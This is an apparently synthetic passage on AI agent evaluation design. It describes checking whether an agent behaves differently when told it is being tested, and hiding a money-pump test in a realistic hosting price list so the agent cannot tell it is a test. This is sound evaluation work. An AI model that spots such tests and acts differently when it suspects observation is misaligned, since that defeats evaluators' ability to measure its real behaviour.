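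The tester can add the same kind of announcement to a random half of the runs and compare the results. If the agent pays the fee equally often in both halves, that is some reassurance. It is not much reassurance if the agent already suspects a test in nearly every run, because it then learns little from the announcement. The comparison would be more informative if the tester could also produce runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test.

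A money pump is particularly difficult to present as ordinary work. The argument requires the agent to know every offer in advance, but few suppliers publish a series of trades that returns the customer to the starting point for a fee. The more completely the tester discloses the decision tree, the more it looks like a puzzle. A partial solution is to hide the tree in material that businesses do publish. For example, a hosting company might have a price list with fees for changing plans, deadlines for each change and a charge for locking in the current contract. An agent that read the list would know everything it needed, and the three offers would reach it days apart in the simulated calendar, among many unrelated purchases.
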